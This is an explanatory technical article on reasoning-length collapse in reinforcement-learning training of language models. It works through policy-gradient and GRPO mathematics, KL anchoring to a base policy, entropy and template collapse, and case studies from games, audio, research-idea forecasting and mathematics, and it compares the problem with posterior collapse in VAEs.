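# Reasoning-length collapse in reinforcement learning, and KL anchoring to the base policy as a remedy

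## What is reasoning-length collapse?

Many language models write out some working before they answer. Given a mathematics problem, such a model tries a method and checks a few steps before stating a result. This working is called the model's rationale, or chain of thought. Developers train models to write useful rationales largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on the answer alone, so training can make the rationale longer or shorter, whichever raises the score.

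Reasoning-length collapse occurs when a model's rationale shrinks to little or no text during training, whether or not task performance also falls. In one run in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length briefly held steady and then fell to nearly zero. Accuracy can suffer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model solved 43% of a set of competition problems when reinforcement learning had trained it to reason first, and 14% when supervised fine-tuning had trained it to answer directly. Collapse also hinders people who oversee a model by reading its rationales, because they cannot inspect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

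### The policy and its reward

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may write for a prompt. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues split the writing into two stages. Given a prompt $p$, the policy draws a rationale $z$ from $\pi_\theta(z \mid p)$. It then draws an answer $a$ from $\pi_\theta(a \mid p, z)$, with both the prompt and the rationale in view. A reward $R(z,a)$ scores the result, and training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected reward over the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

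$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta(z \mid p),\; a \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid p,z)}\,[R(z,a)]$$

Training of this kind is end-to-end when it optimises the rationale and answer together and computes the reward from the answer alone. The simplest reward is 1 if $a$ matches a reference answer $a^\star$ and 0 otherwise. This suits verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. No such program exists for a long proof or an open-ended reply. One substitute is the log-probability reward, $\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p, z)$, which measures how likely the reference answer is under the model, given the rationale it wrote.

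Under both rewards, the rationale matters only through its effect on the answer. If 400 tokens of working (a token is a word or a piece of one) and an empty rationale lead to the same reward, the objective provides no incentive to produce one over the other. A direct answer is one given after an empty or near-empty rationale.

### One training update

No one can compute that expectation exactly, so training works from samples. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward scores them, and the parameters move so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less so. For a reward that does not itself depend on $\theta$, the update follows the policy gradient:

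$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i, a_i \mid p)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i,a_i \mid p)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $i$ more probable. The advantage $A_i$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $A_i$ is negative. It equals the reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward the policy normally earns on that prompt. Subtracting a suitable baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) explains this in its case for simple policy-gradient methods.

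Two common algorithms compute a group-relative advantage, with a baseline taken from a group of responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO gives each correct response an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each wrong one 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. GRPO gives them +1 and −1, since the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the methods differ in practice mainly in where the KL penalty enters and in whether the algorithm clips the size of each update.

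GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. If short responses to a prompt score higher than long ones, the update favours short responses, even if long responses score higher across the dataset. When only the final answer is rewarded, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a useless sentence in a successful rationale gets as much credit as the decisive step. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

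### KL divergence, the base policy and β

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model can do only two things, write a full rationale or answer directly. Before training it reasons with probability 0.9 and answers directly with probability 0.1. After some training the split is even. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained policy from the original is

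$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

The divergence was zero at the start, when the distributions were identical. It reaches 1.76 if the trained model answers directly nine times in ten, and 2.30 if it always does. The order of the two distributions matters. With the original policy as $P$ and the evenly split one as $Q$, the divergence is 0.37 instead of 0.51. Training normally uses the trained policy as $P$. In that order, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) points out, the divergence grows very large when the new policy favours something the old one gave almost no probability. If the original model had answered directly only once in a thousand times, a complete switch to direct answers would give a divergence of 6.9.

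The original model in this comparison is the base policy, also called the reference policy: a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. A KL penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward, with a weight β:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = J(\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid p))\big]$$

β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0 the penalty vanishes. At β = 0.1, the two-outcome model that went from 10% to 100% direct answers would pay 0.23 units of reward for the change. KL anchoring is the use of this penalty to hold the policy near the base policy, and the penalised objective has a known exact optimum, a reweighted version of the base policy.

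There are far too many possible texts to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence. It samples texts from the policy, scores them under both models, and averages the difference in log-probability, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. *DeepSeekMath* set the KL coefficient β to 0.04, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 0.001 in their main runs on verifiable tasks. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term.

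### How to measure the collapse

The most common measure is the number of rationale tokens, averaged over prompts and samples. The result depends on which tokens are counted. Kwiatkowski and colleagues include formatting tokens, such as the markers that open and close the reasoning block, so their models fine-tuned to write no rationale still have a measured length of 5.0. They also trained a Qwen model on proofs with the log-probability reward, and its average length fell from 225.6 tokens to 5.3. Nearly all of the remaining tokens were formatting rather than terse reasoning.

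Other teams measure the whole completion, including the answer. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge content against Netflix guidelines and tracked the mean length of completions that terminated. On a task about sensitive queries, this length fell from about 300 tokens to about 170, which they call "reasoning collapse". Macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights both classes equally, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. They describe the reasoning as shrinking toward zero length, but 170 tokens still leave room for a fair amount of text.

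An average of 170 tokens could come from a model that always writes that many, or from one that writes 300 about half the time and almost nothing the rest of the time. The share of empty rationales distinguishes the two cases. *AdaptR1* (2026) reports a similar measure for a model that learned when to skip its reasoning. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the model's rate of skipped thinking rose from 13% to 51%.

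Some researchers include accuracy in the definition. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as collapsed when mean reasoning length drops below a task-specific threshold (500 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark, for example) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. This definition suits the paper's purpose of detecting damaged runs, but it would miss a model that stopped reasoning without losing accuracy.

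### Efficient shortening

Shortening a model's rationale can improve it. Lee and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a bonus for brevity only when its answer was correct, and ran the same training from two random seeds. The model began at 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per response. After 1,000 steps, one run used 2,571 tokens and still scored 87.8%, while the other used 984 tokens and scored 55.8%. At step 400 their accuracies were within a point of each other, although the second run's responses were already much shorter. Even skipping reasoning frequently can be harmless. In *AdaptR1*, the model's F1 score on MuSiQue improved as it learned to skip.

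Training reward is a poor guide to which of these is happening, and accuracy on problems outside the training set is a better one. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "length collapse" only for runs in which token counts drop sharply while reward keeps rising, and "training collapse" for runs in which both drop. The paper reports length collapse in a Qwen model whose reward took length into account. That setup reached 63.4% on MATH-500, against 78.2% for GRPO with a plain correctness reward, and the paper's case study found that a model had begun recalling final answers by rote.

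### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For a prompt $p$, it is $-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid p)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid p)$, summed over possible responses $y$. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because each update shifts probability towards responses that have already scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. The visible result of low entropy is mode collapse, or diversity collapse, where a policy's samples are nearly all alike.

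Entropy collapse is a loss of variety in a policy's outputs, and reasoning can get shorter or longer when it happens. A policy that writes the same 300-token rationale every time has zero entropy but still writes a full-length rationale, while one that always answers directly may still spread its probability over many different answers. Low entropy is also not reliable evidence of harm, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that its correlation with performance depends heavily on the task.

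### Rationales that ignore the prompt

A model can also go on writing fluent, varied rationales that have stopped responding to the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They separate it from entropy collapse with a standard identity:

$$H(z) = I(p; z) + H(z \mid p)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the total variety of the rationales, $H(z \mid p)$ is the variety among rationales for one prompt, and $I(p;z)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much information a rationale contains about its prompt. In template collapse, $H(z \mid p)$ stays high while $I(p;z)$ falls towards zero. The team detects this by checking whether each rationale is more probable under its own prompt than under any other prompt in the batch. With 64 prompts, rationales unrelated to their prompts would match correctly about 1.6% of the time. Across the team's runs, a mutual-information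 score had a correlation of +0.39 with final task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

The two kinds of collapse can overlap. An always-empty rationale makes every term of the identity zero, so complete length collapse is a form of what Wang, Gui and colleagues call low-entropy collapse. They also found that reasoning length declined in all eight environments they examined, and interpreted this as a behavioural sign of template collapse. A rationale that is getting shorter but is not yet empty may therefore also be losing its connection to the prompt, which a token count does not measure.

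### Lost reasoning in ordinary fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model stop reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose reference answers included explanations but no separate rationale. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of its training texts, so a target with an empty reasoning block teaches the model to leave the block empty. Reinforcement learning has no such target, so reasoning collapses only if the policy itself produces short rationales and earns a good reward with them.

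Twist and colleagues count a rationale as valid if it is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer, and classify the rest as empty, missing or truncated. On the chemistry task, valid rationales fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Llama-R1-8B's rate depended on the format of its training data. It was 0% when the data had no reasoning markers and 71% when the data included an empty marked block. Olmo-3-7B kept about 60%, and most of its failures were truncated rationales.

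The damage spread to tasks outside the fine-tuning data. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen3-8B in its default format produced a valid rationale for only 60% of problems and got 80% of all problems right. It was right on 98% of the problems where it gave a valid rationale, which implies roughly 53% on the others. The model could still reason well but did so less often. These figures come from samples of 256 problems and two training seeds, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

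Twist and colleagues prevented much of this by excluding the empty reasoning block from the training loss, so that the model was no longer trained to leave it empty. At the end of training, 62% of Llama-R1-8B's chemistry rationales were valid. Training on rationales written by a stronger model brought the same model to nearly 100% but failed badly for Olmo-3-7B, which finished with 22% valid rationales on GSM8K. Masking works here because the model learns to skip its reasoning from identifiable tokens in the training data. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, the pressure to skip reasoning comes through the reward, so there are no such tokens to mask.

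## In which training runs has the reasoning collapsed, and in which has it grown?

Reasoning has become shorter during training on small games, multiple-choice questions about audio, and comparisons of research ideas, and longer during training on mathematics and code. Most of these runs rewarded little besides the outcome, and the KL coefficient was 0.001 or lower wherever it was reported, so neither the reward nor the coefficient explains the difference by itself.

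### Small games

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play simple games. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for all but one of their main tasks. On each turn, the model wrote a rationale inside a marked block and then chose its actions. The reward came from the game, with 0.1 subtracted if the response was in the wrong format.

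In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Each attempt lasts up to five turns. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named after professions, such as Teacher and Engineer, one of them riskier but better paid. A reversed version attaches the rewards to the less intuitive profession. The average length of the rationale block, in tokens, changed as follows:

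| Game | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 200, format without a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 | 60.0 |
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| Reversed Bandit | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 | 13.0 |

Most of the drop in length came in the first 100 steps. The values in the last column are not zero, so the count evidently includes some text besides the reasoning. If that column gives the length of this other text, the final reasoning was only about 30 tokens long in Sokoban and about 5 in Bandit.

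In Sokoban, the model could reason less with little loss in performance. After training, it solved 21.5% of puzzles with a rationale and 20.7% without one. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, the model without a rationale solved more, 26.2% against 18.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward is the problem, because it arrives late in a game of several turns and often fails to distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. They found incoherent rationales that still earned high rewards.

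That explanation does not cover Bandit, a single-turn game in which the rationale shrank by a similar proportion. Reasoning also helped there on two professions absent from training, where the model that reasoned chose correctly every time and the one that did not was right 81% of the time. But this advantage could not affect the reward, which depended only on the two professions used in training. A model that has learned which of those earns more reward can probably pick it without reasoning. Rationales stayed longer in the reversed game, where the obvious guess is wrong.

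Wang and colleagues also describe a failure they call the "Echo Trap", in which the model settles into repeated phrasing and its performance eventually falls. The spread of rewards often narrowed before performance fell. In a run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Their stabilised method, StarPO-S, trains mainly on prompts where the model's results vary most. It also removes the KL penalty and relaxes the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, and both changes raised success rates and prolonged stable training. The comparisons of accuracy with and without a rationale come from StarPO-S, so they apply to models trained without a KL penalty.

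### Reasoning collapse in *RAGEN-2*

The follow-up paper by Wang and colleagues, *RAGEN-2*, uses the "Reasoning Collapse" in its title mainly to mean template collapse, in which reasoning of any length, not just short reasoning, can lose its connection to the prompt.

The team's eight falling length curves cover robot manipulation, navigation, drawing in the SVG image format, FrozenLake, two tests of spatial reasoning, and Sokoban with and without the team's proposed remedy. The remedy skips prompts whose sampled responses all earn similar rewards. In a separate comparison on Sokoban, it raised the success rate from 12.9% to 23.6% and more than doubled the score for dependence on the prompt. Since the length curve for Sokoban with the remedy also fell, shorter rationales are weak evidence that a model has stopped responding to its prompts.

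The team also varied the strength of the KL penalty, the strength of a bonus for entropy, and the share of prompts it kept. Changing the KL penalty altered the variety of rationales for a given prompt more than it altered their dependence on the prompt, and it rarely led to clearly better performance. *RAGEN-2* explains this by comparing the sizes of the different parts of an update. For a prompt $p$, the part that comes from the reward obeys

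$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(p) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid p)}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(R \mid p)$ is the variance of the rewards that responses to $p$ earn, and $C$ is a constant. The team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same size in every group. These two terms therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts. The team argues that they gradually erase the differences between rationales for different prompts.

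Training on low-variance prompts hurt performance. When the team trained separate Sokoban models on different quarters of the prompts, success was 21.1% for the quarter with the highest variance and 11.0% for the quarter with the lowest. The evidence against the KL penalty is weaker, because the team measured the penalty together with the entropy bonus, and measured how hard they pushed the policy rather than in which direction. A KL penalty pulls the response to each prompt towards the base policy's response to that same prompt, so it can preserve whatever dependence on the prompt the base policy had. Similarly, a result in the paper's appendix shows that a policy close to the base policy in KL divergence is also close to it in mutual information. The experiments with different KL strengths also tracked entropy and mutual information, not length, so they do not show whether a stronger penalty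 would have kept the rationales long.

### Comparing research ideas

The most abrupt collapse occurred in a model that learned to predict which of two research ideas would work better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and the model had to name the one that scored higher on a public benchmark. A correct choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. There were also two formatting requirements, a reasoning block and a labelled answer, and the response gained half a point for each one it met and lost half a point for each one it missed.

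Mule and colleagues trained the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how the algorithm weights tokens and limits updates. The KL coefficient β was 0.00001, and responses could run to 3,600 tokens. Towards step 24,000, response length jumped and the reward fell sharply. Length then dropped to 9 tokens, enough for the formatting and the answer, and stayed there while the reward returned to its earlier level. They do not explain the spike. Responses may have hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which would have made very short responses score better by comparison.

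The recovery of the reward suggests that the model could choose about as well without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning also supports this, since a Qwen3-8B trained to give only the answer reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the model trained with DAPO. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Mule and colleagues do not specify whether the 72.7% comes from the nine-token stage of training.

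The team then tried to stop the collapse by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and raising β to 0.0001. The model then repeated three or four sentences before its answer. Because the team changed both settings together, the result does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Even the higher β was only 1/400 of the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

Training first on examples of reasoning worked better. The team fine-tuned the model on a small set of explanations drawn from research papers and then applied DAPO, and the model kept writing coherent rationales. When the team instead applied another variant, Dr. GRPO, to the same kind of fine-tuned model, the rationales gradually shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Both models scored 71.4%. Since the task and reward were the same, the choice of algorithm can evidently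 affect whether reasoning collapses, even when it makes no difference to accuracy.

The models trained to reason did slightly better on ideas from fields outside the training data. The Dr. GRPO model scored 49.1% and the fine-tuned DAPO model 48.4%, against 45.7% for the model trained to answer directly. In Bandit, too, reasoning helped most on unfamiliar cases. But the model with the highest score gave superficial rationales, so the gain may not come from the quality of the reasoning.

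### Questions about audio

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, rationales fell to nearly nothing in a run that used plain GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, takes sound as well as text. Its training questions came from a set of about 40,000 on audio clips, and the reward weighted correct answers at 0.9 and correct formatting at 0.1.

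The model's accuracy rose as its reasoning disappeared, from 65.2% to 75.2% on one benchmark, 56.7% to 62.2% on a second, and 60.6% to 63.1% on a third. Some questions about audio depend mostly on hearing the clip correctly, so a rationale adds little. The rationales may not have disappeared from every answer, since the paper's example of a wrong answer from the plain GRPO model still has a one-line justification.

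The main method adds a reward for the rationale. A second model writes criteria for each question, checks the rationale against them, and replaces criteria that no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Rationales then tended to grow too long, because a longer text can satisfy more criteria. A mild length penalty stabilized their length, and accuracy reached 78.0%, 65.8% and 65.9% on the three benchmarks. The plain GRPO run uses the same setup without the rationale reward and length penalty, so the change from shrinking to growing rationales came from the reward rather than from stronger anchoring.

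Reasoning has also collapsed under log-probability rewards, in the Netflix content-judging runs, in the audio model Step-Audio-R1, and in training on visual-spatial questions, where rationales became empty.

### Growth in mathematics and code

The best-known example of growth is DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025). DeepSeek trained it with GRPO on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers and formatting. Its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to about 10,000. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The KL coefficient was 0.001, the same as in the audio run that collapsed.

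Reasoning can also grow longer without a KL penalty. The open project *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on reasoning problems with PPO, an older algorithm that usually trains a second model to estimate its baseline. With a simple correctness reward and no KL penalty, both response length and accuracy increased.

On such problems, a response that skips the working will usually be wrong and earn less reward than one that includes it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that models did much worse on competition problems when they skipped the working.

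Some of the growth may not reflect better reasoning. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length in tokens, so a long wrong response is penalized less per token than a short wrong one. This can encourage longer responses on problems the model usually fails. Mule and colleagues chose DAPO and Dr. GRPO partly because both address this bias.

### The cases compared

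In the table, the last column gives the best available evidence on whether the model needed to reason.

| Run | Model | Reward | KL coefficient (β) | Length | Evidence on direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, *RAGEN* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Game score and format | None in StarPO-S | 307 to 90 tokens | About equal: 20.7%, against 21.5% with a rationale |
| Bandit, *RAGEN* | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Game score and format | None in StarPO-S | 66 to 18 tokens | Worse on new professions: 81% against 100% |
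| Games and spatial tasks, *RAGEN-2* | 3B and 7B models | Varied by task | – | Fell in all eight curves | – |
| Research ideas with DAPO, Mule and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Correctness and format | 0.00001 | Sharp rise, then 9 tokens | Reward recovered at 9 tokens |
| Research ideas with Dr. GRPO after fine-tuning, Mule and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Correctness and format | 0.00001 | Shrank | Better: 77.1% against 71.4% |
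| Audio questions with plain GRPO, *Evolving Rubrics* | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Correctness and format | 0.001 | Fell to nearly zero | Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 base | Correctness and format | 0.001 | Hundreds to about 10,000 tokens | Much worse on similar problems |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5 base | Correctness | None | Grew | Much worse on similar problems |

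Reasoning often collapses when answering directly earns about as much reward as reasoning first, and often grows when answering directly earns less. This pattern concerns reward on the training problems, so Bandit can fit it even though reasoning helps on new professions. The KL coefficient does not distinguish the runs where reasoning collapsed from those where it grew, but none of these runs used a coefficient large enough to show what strong anchoring would do.

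Reasoning does not always collapse when direct answers work well. After fine-tuning on explanations, the DAPO model kept its rationales on a task where the model trained to answer directly scored higher. This may be because a model fine-tuned on explanations rarely writes a bare answer, so reinforcement learning has few to reward.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The collapsed models have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could also run to tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 1,024 in the audio run. The collapses on research ideas and audio each rest on a single training curve, not repeated with other random seeds, and several papers show length only as a plotted line. The comparisons with direct answers are also uneven. In the research-idea study, the direct model was trained by supervised fine-tuning and the others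 by reinforcement learning, so the training method may explain part of the gap, rather than the missing rationale.

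## Why does rewarding only the answer shorten the reasoning?

An answer-only reward gives no bonus for short rationales, so something else in training must cause the shortening. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can act in the same run. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested some of these causes but write that they have no complete explanation.

### No reward for the rationale itself

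A response consists of a rationale $z_i$ and an answer $a_i$, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The policy-gradient update therefore splits into two parts:

$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i, a_i \mid p) = A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid p) + A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid p, z_i)$$

The first part of the update changes how the model reasons, and the second changes how it answers after reasoning. Both use the same advantage, which comes from the answer, so neither rewards the rationale itself.

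*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model rewarded only for its answer can earn nearly the full reward with either short or very long reasoning. In the paper's task, a model is given the shuffled links of two separate chains and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain that contains that point. The paper constructs two models that both earn nearly the full reward. One walks straight along the chain, while the other mostly steps backwards and can wander for any length of time before it reaches the end.

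Indifference to length makes collapse possible but does not explain it. Consider a small update of size $\eta$ that changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage. The mean length $L$ of the responses to a prompt then changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(L, R)$$

Response length falls when shorter responses to the same prompt get higher rewards, and rises when longer ones do. If length and reward are unrelated, the update doesn't push length up or down. Real updates also change the probability of responses outside the sample, so this is an approximation.

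### Shorter rationales that score better

Suppose a model writes four rationales for one prompt and receives a log-probability reward for each. RLOO then gives these advantages:

| Rationale length (tokens) | Reward | Mean of the other rewards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.3 | −1.03 | −0.27 |
| 300 | −1.2 | −1.07 | −0.13 |
| 100 | −1.1 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.8 | −1.20 | +0.40 |

The update makes the 20-token rationale more likely and the two longest less likely. Suppose the four rationales start equally likely, and each update multiplies their probabilities by $e$ raised to the advantage, then rescales them to sum to 1. One update lowers the average length from 205 tokens to 169. Ten updates with the same rewards lower it to 23.

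Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that short rationales could score better early in training because the base model has had little practice at answering after a rationale. They also suggest that a rationale may lower the score simply by separating the answer from the question. Before training, their models tended to assign lower log-probabilities to the reference answer when the rationale was longer.

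The form of the reward affects how strongly training pushes the model to shorten its reasoning. If a long proof made every log-probability in the table 100 lower, a log-probability reward would give the same RLOO advantages, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. But if the reward were the probability itself, all four rewards would be below $10^{-43}$, and the model would learn almost nothing from them. In the team's proof runs with a probability reward, Qwen's rationales stayed at 225 tokens and its predictions did not improve. This reward does not reliably prevent shortening, however, since on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it shortened Qwen's rationales from 84 tokens to 17.

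Correct responses also tend to be shorter in mathematics, where reasoning often grows. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Song and Zheng (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's correct responses on AIME 2024 averaged about 19,000 characters and its wrong ones about 52,000. Harder problems account for part of the gap, but correct responses were usually shorter even on the same problem.

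The results in *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why shortening need not end in empty rationales. The paper sorts mathematics problems by how often Qwen3 models solved them. On problems that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct responses and fell on either side. Length made little difference on easier and harder problems. Shortening can therefore improve accuracy until responses reach that peak, but reduces it beyond that point. If a model can answer directly, there may be no such peak to keep the reasoning from shrinking further.

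### Credit spread over many tokens

Every token in a rationale receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the answer. If a single token decides whether the answer is right, the others add only noise to the gradient, and that noise grows roughly with the square root of their number. The gradient from a 400-token rationale is then about ten times noisier than the gradient from a 4-token one, and it takes about a hundred times as many samples to get an equally clear signal. The model can therefore get better at answering directly while the gradient from long reasoning is still too noisy to learn from.

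Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest this may explain why rationales shortened early in their mathematics runs with log-probability rewards. The rationales later recovered, and on the MATH dataset Qwen's averaged 222 tokens before training and 381 at the end. On proofs, the rationales never recovered, though they might have with longer training. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on proofs with a related method for roughly ten times as long, using larger batches, and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning.

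Two observations count against this explanation. Probability rewards produced no dip on the same mathematics problems, although credit is just as hard to assign there. Rewarding the model for keeping its rationales long should also have helped if long rationales only needed time to catch up, but it did not.

### Answers that no longer need the rationale

Log-probability rewards add a more direct route to collapse. The reward itself depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient has an extra term:

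$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid p) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)\big]$$

The first term teaches the model to write rationales that make the reference answer likely. The second raises the probability of that answer after whatever rationale the model wrote. Tang and colleagues point out that the second term resembles supervised fine-tuning, and that the whole gradient reduces to supervised fine-tuning when there is no rationale.

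RLOO subtracts a baseline from the reward in the first term, so that term vanishes when all the sampled rationales earn the same reward. The second term has no baseline and keeps training the answer. As the model learns to produce the answer after any rationale, the rewards for different rationales converge, and the signal for better reasoning weakens. Even a small advantage for shorter rationales can then shorten the reasoning.

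The results on proofs fit this account. Llama's rationales shrank from 474 tokens to 9. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the reference text, ended at 3.04, the same as after supervised fine-tuning without rationales.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested the idea by first fine-tuning a model on reference answers placed after rationales, without training on the rationale tokens. Rationale length then stayed stable during reinforcement learning, which suggests that collapse depends partly on how much the model still has to learn about answering after a rationale. However, the final model performed only as well as supervised fine-tuning, so keeping the rationales brought no measurable benefit.

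With a plain correctness reward, the advantage is the only training signal on the answer tokens, so this constant pull is absent. The model can still get better at answering directly whenever it samples direct answers that are correct. The audio run in which accuracy rose as the rationales disappeared is consistent with this but does not test it.

Long answers may also reduce the need for a separate rationale. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model can reason in its internal layers while it writes a long proof, but that a short mathematical answer has too few tokens for this. They propose testing the idea on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

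### The parallel with posterior collapse

Researchers met a similar failure earlier in variational autoencoders (VAEs). These models use an encoder $q(z \mid x)$ to turn each data point $x$ into a hidden code $z$, and a decoder $p(x \mid z)$ to reconstruct the data from the code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to the prior $p(z)$, which does not depend on the data point. In posterior collapse, the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every input, so the code carries no information and the decoder ignores it.

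*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) credits Bowman and colleagues (2016) with finding that VAEs often ignore the latent code when the decoder is flexible. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) explains that a decoder that predicts each word from the previous words can fit the data well without the code. The problem is especially common with text, according to *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019).

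A language model is a very strong decoder of this kind. Tang and colleagues make the connection explicit by treating the rationale as the hidden variable. The probability of the reference answer is then an average over all the rationales the model might write, and the log-probability reward gives a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z[\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)] \ge \mathbb{E}_z[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p,z)]$$

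The two sides are equal when every rationale gives the answer the same probability, which happens when the model ignores its rationales or never writes any. If the probabilities differ between rationales, the right-hand side is lower. For example, if half of a model's rationales give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 but the average log-probability is −1.20. A direct answer with a probability of 0.4 has a log-probability of −0.92. The log-probability reward therefore favours the direct answer, even though it is right less often. A probability reward favours reasoning, which may help explain why probability rewards caused no dip in mathematics.

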